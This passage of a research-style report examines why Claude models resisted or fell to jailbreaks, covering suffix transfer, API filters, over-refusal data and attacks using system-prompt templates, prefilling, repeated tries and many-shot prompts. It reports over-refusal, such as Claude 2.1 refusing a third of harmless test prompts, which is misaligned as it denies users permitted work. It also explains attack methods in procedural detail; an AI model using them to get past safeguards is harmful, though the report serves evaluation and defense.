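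The researchers included this student among 21 surrogates or combinations of surrogates and built three suffixes on each. Almost nothing transferred to Llama 2 7B Chat, even from the surrogate that did best against it. So a suffix built on a distilled copy of a model does not necessarily work on the original, probably because the student copied the teacher's refusals but not its robustness, and the suffixes exploited weaknesses the teacher didn't have.

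Suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction even between two closely related models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat. Angell and colleagues may have found more transfer because their targets were easier to break or because their attack was stronger. They built each suffix to elicit a full harmful answer, which they obtained from the student after disabling its refusals, whereas the standard attack tries to elicit only an agreeable opening.

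If Claude 2 was like Llama 2 Chat, a better surrogate would have helped attackers only a little. If it was like the targets in the 2025 study, the 2% success rate probably understated its weakness. Neither study can show which was true. Meade and colleagues also stress that suffixes that transfer to robust models may exist, and that their results show only that GCG does not find them reliably. The journal version of their work, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and says that the suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

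### Later suffixes on newer models

Besides choosing a surrogate that resembles the target, attackers can improve transfer by changing what the search aims for. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* by adding an objective that directly disables the model's tendency to refuse. Their suffixes worked on GPT-4o 76% of the time and on o1-preview, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, 48% of the time. They also found that a suffix could transfer even if they had built it on a single model and a single harmful request. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from a weak search rather than from the difference between models. Their main listed results cover models from OpenAI and DeepSeek but not Claude, so those results don't show whether Claude would have resisted this attack too.

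*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, did include Claude in its tests. These tests used instructions hidden in material an agent reads, not jailbreaks. The researchers kept only cases in which the GCG strings had worked on Qwen3-4B, then tried the same strings on other models. Some strings were made for a single task and others for many tasks at once.

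| Target | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the surrogate | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attack still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the surrogate, so the difference in size alone did not stop it. The researchers conclude that belonging to the same family matters more than size. This fits the idea that the surrogate's ties to OpenAI gave Claude an advantage in 2023. When the surrogate came from neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's model family, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both resisted almost every attack.

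But OpenAI and Anthropic also had about two years to strengthen their models before releasing these. In the same study, a version of TAP that adapted its prompts to GPT-5 directly succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 was hard to attack even without a surrogate, so its differences from Qwen can't be the only reason for its low transfer rate. The study also used only one surrogate, and notes that building strings on several models at once might have improved transfer, as it may have done on Claude Instant in 2023.

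### Results that the surrogate cannot explain

The strongest evidence that Claude 2 had some robustness of its own is the comparison with Claude Instant. Anthropic made both models, and neither model's outputs were used to train Vicuna or Guanaco. Yet the suffix built on those two families worked on about 20 times as many requests to Claude Instant as to Claude 2. Dissimilarity to Vicuna and Guanaco could explain this gap only if Claude 2 was much less like them than Claude Instant was. Outsiders could not check this with Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, because it requires access to a model's internal representations.

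PAIR didn't use a surrogate model. It revised its prompts using Claude's own replies, but still never broke Claude 2.1 in its main test, so a poor match between surrogate and target can't be the reason it failed. Either PAIR's attacker model was bad at finding Claude's weaknesses, or Claude's safety training or the filters around it stopped the prompts.

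## How much filters, safety training and over-refusal contributed

The evidence suggests that Claude 2's refusals came mainly from safety training that taught it to recognise jailbreak prompts, rather than from a filter that blocked them or a tendency to refuse anything that looked risky. Claude 2 resisted well over a hundred prompts that worked on Claude Instant, which a filter shared by both models can't explain. Claude models also did best in a test where there was nothing harmful to filter or refuse. Excess caution probably helped too, since Claude 2.1 refused about a third of a set of harmless prompts.

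The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| If this was the main cause | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Filters | Jailbreaks that fail on Claude work once Anthropic switches the filters off. A prompt that gets through to one Claude model gets through to others behind the same filter. |
| Safety training | Success rates stay low without filters. Claude does best against attacks like those in its training. |
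| Over-refusal | Versions of Claude that refuse more harmless requests are harder to jailbreak. Claude has no advantage when there is nothing to refuse. |

Only Anthropic could switch its filters off, so outside researchers had to rely on indirect evidence.

### Whether the API had a filter

Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website often gave no answer to their prompts, apparently because a filter had found inappropriate content before the prompts reached the model. They believed the API did not have this filter. But *HarmBench* describes the Claude API in its appendix as having filters that users could not remove, which made it impossible to measure the robustness of the models alone. The same was true of Google's Gemini Pro. As far as the *HarmBench* researchers knew, OpenAI's API had no filters, so their benchmark compared Claude plus its filters with GPT-4 on its own.

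The disagreement affects what the 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 means. Zou and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which the API allowed and the website did not, so they almost certainly ran their main test through the API. If they were right about the filter, the 2.1% measures the attack's success against the model itself.

Anthropic's documents from the period confirm that it used filters, but not whether they covered the API, the consumer services or both. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, a letter dated 5 October 2023, has a section called *Identifiers of AI-generated material* that describes classifiers Anthropic ran on users' prompts to detect policy violations. In some cases the company blocked the model from responding. The section gives separate data-retention periods for the API and the consumer services, but it does not specify which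 of them the classifiers covered. In its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September, Anthropic warned that it might adjust the safety settings of a user's "in-product experience", which sounds more like the website than the API.

An undated help page for businesses, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, suggests that the API also had safety filters. Anthropic wrote it while the API was in closed beta, and told customers that it was improving "our safety filters" in response to feedback. It probably wouldn't have told API customers this if the filters existed only on the website. On another help page, Anthropic offered API customers "additional safety filters" on request. "Additional" could mean that some filters were already on by default, or only that these came on top of the model's own training.

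Both groups of researchers may have been right about what they tested. Zou and colleagues published in July 2023 and *HarmBench* appeared in February 2024, so Anthropic could have added API filters in between. Zou and colleagues could also have missed a filter that did not block anything. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes a system called "prompt modification". When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system told the model to respond even more cautiously, and it stopped the model from responding only in severe cases. A user whose prompt had been modified would get an ordinary refusal in Claude's own words. It is unclear whether Anthropic was already modifying API prompts in July 2023.

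Filters could also have distorted the experiments. An undated help page, *Our Approach to User Safety*, describes "enhanced" filters that Anthropic could apply temporarily to users who repeatedly broke its rules. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account looks like such a user. If Anthropic tightened the filters partway through a study, Claude would have seemed more robust in the study than it would have been against an attacker with a new account. Researchers could check for this by repeating their first prompts from a new account at the end of the study.

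### What a filter cannot explain

When Claude Instant and Claude 2 were given identical prompts, the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 146 of 388 requests to Claude Instant and on seven to Claude 2. Any filter that treated the two models' prompts alike must have let those 146 through, so something else stopped Claude 2 from complying with at least 139 of them. Anthropic could have put a stricter filter in front of Claude 2, or the same added instruction to be cautious could have had more effect on it. A difference in training is a simpler explanation, though the experiment can't rule the others out.

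The results for Claude v1.3 in *Jailbroken* are also hard to attribute to a filter. Claude refused all 32 requests when they were asked plainly, but complied with 15 when they came between harmless tasks and with eight when the prompt set style rules such as avoiding long words. Unlike Base64, these attacks left the harmful request in readable English, so a filter that looked for harmful requests should have caught many of them. Either the API had no such filter in May 2023 or the filter missed a lot.

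Llama 2 resisted some of the same attacks without a filter, so low attack success rates like Claude's don't require one, even if Claude had one. Researchers could run Llama 2 on their own computers, with nothing between the prompt and the model. PAIR still did almost as badly against it as against the Claude models in the main test by Chao and colleagues.

### Filters become an open part of the defence

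Anthropic later built filters specifically to stop jailbreaks, and measured what they added. *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, describes two classifiers, one that checks prompts and one that checks replies. Anthropic made them as follows:

1. Staff wrote a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. They called it a constitution, but it is separate from the one used to train Claude itself.
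2. A language model generated example prompts and replies for each kind.
3. The researchers varied these examples, for instance by rewording them or putting them into known jailbreak formats.
4. They trained the classifiers on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data without retraining Claude.

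The researchers then attacked the same model with and without its classifier filters, a comparison outsiders could not make on Claude 2. The filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that the model's own training had let through. They also raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

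MediaPost's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier Challenges 'Jailbreaking'* reports that an earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people seeking a bounty, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The later version added few refusals, but the 3,000-hour result didn't come from that version. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*, the successful attacks mostly worked around the classifiers. Some attackers replaced dangerous terms with innocent ones, and others buried the request in extra detail. Many-shot jailbreaking, which had worked on Claude 2.0, failed.

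These results are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's filters worked in 2023, because the company designed the later classifiers against jailbreaks and attackers had better methods by then. But the drop from 86% to 4.4% shows that a filter can provide most of a system's resistance, so the warning in *HarmBench* about Claude's API is serious.

Anthropic has since been much more open about where its filters apply. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells API customers that classifiers check both inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes block legitimate requests. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* mentions filters that ship with Anthropic's models, so customers who use Claude through Google get them too. Anthropic also has a successor to prompt modification,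 which it calls "response steering". For example, it may add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects a possible attempt to create spam or malware.

Some outsiders now get the access that would have settled the dispute over Claude 2. Anthropic vets some users and lets them work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Anthropic reports that American and British government institutes also tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

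For Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits for a security test | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
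| Benign use | Debugging code | Allow, with some false positives |

The last two rows include requests that Anthropic would rather allow but blocks to be safe. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so filters can also cause over-refusal.

At launch, Fable 5 was to "fall back" to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a safeguard for high-risk queries, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests. Silent downgrades are a worse version of the problem with Claude 2, because a tester could score one model's replies as another's.

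Worries about jailbreaks continued even with the extra filters. ITPro reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after the US government claimed there was a jailbreak risk, though the company suggested the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic later made the model available again.

### Signs of training in the pattern of failures

At Claude 2's launch, Anthropic claimed to have improved the model's "underlying safety" and made it "harder to prompt to produce offensive or dangerous output". This describes work on the model, not a filter, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence. Which attacks succeeded and failed against Claude v1.3 in *Jailbroken* is more useful evidence. The attacks compared here all used the same 32 requests.

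| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate, in a data format | 53% | 0% |
| Wikipedia article with a given title | 50% | 0% |
| Rules of style, in a data format | 34% | 9% |
| Rules of style, such as no long words | 22% | 25% |
| Request for a poem | 12% | 12% |

Claude was far more robust than GPT-4 against some attacks and no better against others. Training against particular kinds of attack would produce this unevenness, whereas general caution should have lowered the success rates of most attacks. Role-play prompts failed against Claude, which fits this explanation because Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse them. Small differences in the table mean nothing, since 22% is seven requests and 25% is eight.

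*HarmBench* also concluded that training data and methods affect robustness far more than model size does. It tested four attacks on six families of models, with sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, although earlier research had suggested they would be. Differences between families were much larger.

Attack success rates were stable across model sizes within a family, which makes it less likely that Claude 2 was robust simply because it was large. The comparison could not include Claude, since Anthropic has not disclosed its models' sizes. It also can't isolate safety training, because families differ in pretraining data and design too. The large gap between Claude Instant and Claude 2 doesn't fit the pattern of stable rates. If size was not the reason, Anthropic probably changed something important in training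 between the two models.

Anthropic learned of GCG only after it had released Claude 2, so training against GCG specifically can't explain the model's resistance to the attack's suffixes. That resistance must have had a more general source.

The creators of *HarmBench* also tested how far training alone can protect a model. They took Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained it while attacking it with GCG. At each step, GCG improved some of a pool of 180 attack prompts, and the researchers then adjusted the model to resist them by minimising two losses:

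away = −log p(anything other than the target | prompt)

toward = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The away loss penalizes the model for assigning probability to the target, which is the agreeable opening that GCG tries to produce. If an attack raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is −log(1 − 0.9), or 2.30. Once training lowers it to 0.1, the loss is 0.11. The toward loss falls as a standard refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful.

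GCG succeeded on the trained model only 5.9% of the time, even with full access to its gradients, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, which write ordinary sentences instead of strings of tokens. Claude v1.3 was similarly uneven, with strong resistance to role-play but little to combined prompts. The experiment shows that training can make a model very hard to break with suffixes, but there is no evidence that Anthropic used this method on Claude 2.

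### A test with nothing harmful in it

In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, a November 2023 study from Google DeepMind, Freeman, Culp and colleagues tried to convince language models of wrong answers to simple sums. The study is useful here, even though it wasn't about jailbreaks, because filters and refusal training should make no difference when nobody asks for anything harmful.

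They used one model as the attacker and another as the target:

1. The attacker receives a sum with a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and writes an argument that would lead to it.
2. The researchers insert the argument into a prompt that asks the target for the answer.
3. If the target gives the wrong answer, they keep the argument as a successful attack. Otherwise, the attacker tries again.

One successful argument goes from the correct sum 2 + 2 = 4 to the unsupported claim that 4 = 5. The main tests used sums of small numbers, which the target could easily have worked out.

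The researchers tried such arguments on Claude, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 wrote the most effective ones. Arguments written by GPT models fooled other GPT models and PaLM 2 fairly often. The Claude models were the most resistant, but the researchers found arguments that misled every model they tested. Larger versions of PaLM 2 did not seem more robust than smaller ones, and *HarmBench* later found much the same for jailbreaks.

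A question about 2 + 2 contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to block, and a refusal was not the right answer. So at least some of Claude's resistance to misleading prompts came from something other than filters or refusals. Greater skill at arithmetic was probably not the reason, since Anthropic reported that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on a set of school maths problems and Claude 2 scored 88.0%.

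Perhaps Claude was less willing to accept a user's false claims. Freeman and colleagues connect their attacks to sycophancy, models' tendency to repeat errors that a user states with confidence. A model trained to resist sycophancy might also be harder to persuade to answer a harmful request. This would fit Claude's resistance to Zeng and colleagues' persuasion prompts, which worked on Llama 2.

The link is speculative, because a model could be good at recognising false sums but bad at recognising harmful requests, or the reverse. Freeman and colleagues also compared the companies' models using only one style of argument in their main results. The study shows that filters and refusals can't fully explain why Claude was hard to mislead, but not how much they contributed to the jailbreak results.

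### How much Claude refused by mistake

Claude's critics said it resisted jailbreaks because it refused too much. One sign of this is that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless question inside the role-play prompts in *Jailbroken*, so it must have been reacting to the prompt around the question. Its perfect score against AIM is therefore no evidence that it could detect a harmful request inside a role-play.

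This kind of over-refusal does users little harm, because someone with a harmless question has no reason to put it inside a well-known jailbreak. Refusing harmless questions in ordinary prompts is a bigger problem, and Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude 2.1 did this often. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the prompts in XSTest, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. XSTest consists of about 200 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

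Anthropic also tested its models on real conversations between users and chatbots. The Claude 2 models refused harmless messages much more often than the Claude 3 models. In one example, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus outlined the plot. Anthropic gives no figures on these tests for GPT-4, Claude 2's main rival, so the tests don't establish that Claude 2 was the more cautious of the two.

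A model that refuses plain harmful requests can still be easy to jailbreak. Claude Instant and Claude 2 both refused every plain AdvBench request, but adversarial suffixes worked far more often on Claude Instant. Claude v1.3 also refused every plain request in *Jailbroken*, but it complied with most of them when they were placed inside the strongest combined prompts.

A rough calculation also suggests that over-refusal was too small to explain Claude's lead. In *HarmBench*, PAIR succeeded on 39.3% of requests to GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 had also refused 35.1% of prompts at random, the rate at which Claude 2.1 refused harmless ones in XSTest. PAIR's success rate would have fallen to 39.3% × (1 − 0.351), or about 25.5%. Its actual success rate on Claude 2.1 was 2.8%. But real refusals aren't random, and an overcautious model will refuse a suspicious-looking jailbreak much more often than a question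 about Python, so over-refusal could have contributed more than this calculation suggests.

Results from the next generation of Claude give some support to that possibility. Claude 3 Opus refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 2.1, and PAIR seemed to work on it more often than on Claude 2, though different teams ran those two tests. Anthropic may have made the model somewhat less robust by making it less cautious.

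## Attacks adapted to Claude's interface and repeated many times

Claude 2.1 had withstood PAIR, TAP and transferred GCG suffixes almost completely, but none of these attacks used features specific to Anthropic's API. In April 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion published *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, which adapted the attack to each model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 both complied with all 50 harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied when given a handwritten prompt. Claude 2.1 refused the same prompt every time and complied only when the researchers used prefilling to write the first words of its reply.

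### A template, a search and many tries

The attack starts with a template, a fixed text into which the researchers insert each request. Much like the combined prompts in *Jailbroken*, the template gives the model rules against refusing, lists words to avoid, calls the request hypothetical and dictates the start of the answer. On GPT-3.5, the template alone succeeded on every request.

For harder models, the researchers add a suffix of 25 tokens and improve it by random search:

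1. They change a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random.
2. They send the prompt and read off the probability that the model's reply will begin with "Sure".
3. If the probability has risen, they keep the change. If not, they go back to the previous suffix.
4. They repeat this up to 10,000 times.

Suppose the current suffix gives "Sure" a probability of 1%. The search discards a change that lowers this to 0.8%, keeps one that raises it to 3%, and then tries to improve on 3%. GCG also tries to make the response start by agreeing, but it needs gradients. Random search needs only one probability, so it can be run on GPT-4, because OpenAI's API returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. The researchers saved many queries by starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Most searches then took fewer than 200 steps.

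Anthropic's API did not report token probabilities, so the researchers could not run the search on Claude. They used a transfer attack, sending Claude suffixes from GPT-4. They also varied where in the prompt they put the template and tried each request up to 100 times. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may work later.

### Claude 2.0 gave in and Claude 2.1 did not

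The researchers either put the whole template in the user's message or moved most of it into the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Position of the template | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | User's message | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Mostly system prompt | 40% | 52% | 54% |
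| Claude 2.0 | User's message | 2% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude 2.0 | Mostly system prompt | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | User's message | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | Mostly system prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving the template to the system prompt increased the attack's success against Claude 2.0 more than repeating the attack 100 times did. Anthropic may have trained the model to give more weight to the system prompt, or trained it mainly against jailbreaks in users' messages. The results don't show which explanation is right, but an attacker with API access could use the method either way.

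The suffix seems to have contributed nothing on Claude 2.0. In a separate test, apparently of the template alone, the success rates on the first try were 6% in the user's message and 92% with the system prompt. The suffix mattered far more on Claude 3 Sonnet, a later model, where it raised the rate from 2% to 86% in the user's message. So Claude 2.0's failure here resulted from plain English instructions written by a person, and had little to do with whether the model resembled GPT-4, the surrogate.

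Claude 2.1 refused all 10,000 attempts, 5,000 for each position of the template. Because the two models were so similar, a change in safety training or the surrounding software was probably responsible. The change may have been narrow, and these results don't show how well it worked against other attacks.

The contrast also makes exact version names important. According to Anthropic's API documentation, customers could once request "claude-2" and receive minor upgrades automatically. A study that used this name throughout November 2023 could have started on a model that the template broke 90% of the time and finished on one that it never broke.

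### What 100 tries add

If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100. With the template in the user's message, the measured success rate against Claude 2.0 also started at 2%, but it reached only 12% after 10 tries and 48% after 100.

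Part of the difference could be chance, since 2% of 50 requests is a single success. There is also a systematic reason, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The formula holds for each request separately but not for the average over many requests, because attacks succeed much less often on some requests than on others.

Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success on each try and the other half have none. The average success rate on the first try is 2%, as before. After 10 tries it is 17%, and after 100 tries it is 49%, close to what the researchers measured. More tries can't raise it above 50%.

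This is why real tries are not independent. A refusal is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, so each failure lowers the chance that the next try will work. In the example, after 100 failures on a request, an attacker's chance on the next try is about 0.07%, down from 2% at the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on jailbreaking data from Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 requests from *HarmBench*. The success rate for each request rose as the formula predicts, while the average rose more slowly on most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request eventually worked on it, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

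In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered the prompt before each try, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals. A single plain request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate reached 41% after 100 altered prompts and 78% after 10,000. The researchers read every apparent jailbreak themselves to remove the automated judge's false alarms.

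After 500 tries, altered prompts had succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as prompts repeated unchanged on each of three leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, repeating a prompt unchanged barely raised the success rate. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues more generally that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ in either the prompt or the model's behavior.

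When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had already worked, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. At that rate, ten independent tries would get at least one harmful reply 89% of the time. Zou and colleagues took one reply per prompt from Claude 2 at temperature zero, so their 2.1% success rate doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would have succeeded.

How far the success rate would climb beyond 10,000 tries is less certain. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results:

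−log(success rate) = a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side fell by a factor of about 3.6, from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000. If it fell by the same factor again, the success rate would be about 93% at a million tries. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, so a forecast that far beyond the data could be badly wrong.

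### Writing the first words of Claude's reply

Prefilling was an ordinary feature of Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping introductions, getting output in a fixed format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it to start Claude's reply with a sentence agreeing to the harmful request, and they needed no suffix or search.

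The next table gives two success rates for each test. The first uses GPT-4 as the judge, and the second uses the rule-based judge of Zou and colleagues, which checks for refusal phrases.

| Attack | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Template without prefilling, 1 try | 92% / 92% | 0% / 0% |
| Template with prefilling, 1 try | 92% / 90% | 14% / 68% |
| Template with prefilling, 10 tries | 100% / 92% | 64% / 70% |
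| Template with prefilling, 100 tries | 100% / 92% | 100% / 86% |
| Prefilling alone, 1 try | 30% / 70% | 16% / 42% |
| Prefilling alone, 10 tries | 68% / 86% | 54% / 64% |

In the rows with the template, most of the template was in the system prompt. As judged by GPT-4, adding prefilling to the template didn't improve the attack on the first try against Claude 2.0. On Claude 2.1, prefilling worked about as well without the template, since 14% and 16% differ by only one request. The two models had different weaknesses, so an attacker who knew only what had worked on Claude 2.0 would have spent most of their effort on the template rather than prefilling when attacking Claude 2.1.

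Repetition mattered much more on Claude 2.1. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time on the first try and 64% of the time within ten tries. The ten-try rate was again lower than predicted, since ten independent tries would have given 78%.

### Why a few words can bypass a refusal

A language model writes each token in light of the tokens already there, including any that someone else wrote. The probability of a harmful reply that begins by agreeing is therefore

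p(agreeing opening) × p(harmful continuation | agreeing opening)

Suppose safety training has lowered the first factor to 0.1% but left the second at 80%. The model will give such a reply only 0.08% of the time and look very safe. If an attacker supplies the opening, the first factor no longer matters and the rate rises to 80%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training works roughly this way in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. They compared each safety-trained model with its base version, which had no safety training, by the probabilities each gave to the tokens of harmful answers. These probabilities differed most for the first few tokens and were much more alike further into the answer. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening tokens, the safety-trained models'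 rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

The effect also works in reverse. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started each reply with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

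They suggest that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in how to recover from one.

Qi and colleagues point out that Claude's prefilling feature exposed it to the same attack, though they did not run these tests on Claude. Claude 2.0 fits their account only partly, because the template jailbroke it without prefilling. Claude 2.1 fits better, because it never complied when it wrote its own opening but did at least sometimes when the opening was prefilled.

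### How far to trust the 100%

GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. On the first try against Claude 2.1 with the template and prefilling, GPT-4 gave 7 of the 50 replies a 10, while the rule-based judge counted 34 as jailbreaks. At least 27 replies therefore contained no listed refusal phrase but scored below 10. In those replies, Claude 2.1 may have continued from the supplied opening and then given something vague or harmless.

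After 100 tries, GPT-4 gave the higher success rate this time, at 100% compared with 86% for the rule. The rule's rate on Claude Instant fell from 92% to 90% with more tries, which could not have happened if success on any try had counted. The rule therefore seems to have been applied to one reply per request, probably the one that GPT-4 had rated highest. If so, seven of the Claude 2.1 replies that GPT-4 counted as successes contained a refusal phrase. Some may have been refusals that GPT-4 misclassified, and others may have been harmful answers with a warning attached.

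If a judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, it would count 63% of requests as broken after 100 independent tries each, even if the model never complied. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), simply repeating harmful requests had a success rate of 100% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% when the researchers read them informally.

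GPT-4 can't have mistaken many of Claude 2.1's ordinary refusals for compliance, because it judged none of the 10,000 replies to the transferred prompts to be successful jailbreaks. But a prefilled reply opens with an agreeing sentence, which makes a refusal easier to mistake for compliance. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that two other language models used as judges also found near-perfect success rates in almost all cases. The true success rate of prefilling against Claude 2.1 could still be well below 100%, but GPT-4 would have to have made a great many errors for it to be near the transferred prompts' 0%.

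### What the fixed prompts missed

If the researchers had stopped after the transferred prompts, Claude 2.1 would have had a perfect record over 10,000 tries. They argue that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks, such as the one in *HarmBench*, can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. The prompts and replies prove an attack success rate of 100%, but if the rate is lower, an untried attack might do better.

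Claude 2.1 still resisted the template with prefilling far better than the other six Claude models in the study on the first try. The attack's success rate was 14% against Claude 2.1, and the next lowest was 76%, against Claude 3 Opus. People using Claude's chat website could not prefill a reply, so the model's refusal of the template still protected it there. The results with and without prefilling suggest that Claude 2.1 was very good at recognising one kind of suspicious prompt but much less good at stopping once it had apparently agreed.

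### Whether Anthropic still allows prefilling

Andriushchenko and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack in March 2024. They later said that nobody had fixed it quickly, and suggested that a fix was perhaps not a high priority because Anthropic's policy did not rate its then-current models as a substantial danger to the public.

In January 2025, Anthropic even extended prefilling to replies in which Claude was using tools, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The company left prefilling out of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, without giving a reason in the notes. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update notice for developers who build AI agents, says that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. In October 2026, Anthropic warned customers moving to Claude Haiku 5.5 that prefilling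 could return an error.

Removing the feature blocks the easiest way to supply the opening of a reply, but an attacker can still try to get the model to write that opening itself, as suffixes and templates do. As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training models on example replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This often made several kinds of attack less successful on the open models they tested. Anthropic retired Claude 2.0 and 2.1 on 21 July 2025, so the later attacks can no longer be tested on them through the public API.

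## Many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0

In April 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Claude 2.0 complied with at most about 1% of requests after eight shots, but with between 39% and 73% after 205, depending on the kind of request. When the researchers trained models to resist the attack, it needed more shots but still worked.

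### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red, sky:", the model will probably continue with "blue", even without instructions to name colors. Researchers call this in-context learning. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples are in the prompt.

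The same ability can work against safety training. If a prompt contains a conversation in which an assistant explains how to pick a lock, the most natural continuation is for the assistant to answer the next question too. Other researchers had tried this in 2023 with a few examples, under names such as "In-Context Attack" and "Few-Shot Hacking". But as Anthropic explains in its announcement of many-shot jailbreaking, a safety-trained model usually still refuses the final question after only a handful of examples.

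Longer context windows let attackers use far more examples. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens. The longest prompts in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests had nearly 70,000, well within Claude 2's window of 100,000. If these were the 205-shot prompts, each shot took about 340 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have had room for only 11. The attack hardly worked on Claude 2.0 with so few shots, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have seen almost no sign of the weakness. The researchers warn that a seemingly harmless update, such as a longer window, can create a new vulnerability.

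### How the researchers built the prompts

They made the prompts in four steps:

1. They used a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, to write questions that would break the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
2. The same model wrote an answer to each question.
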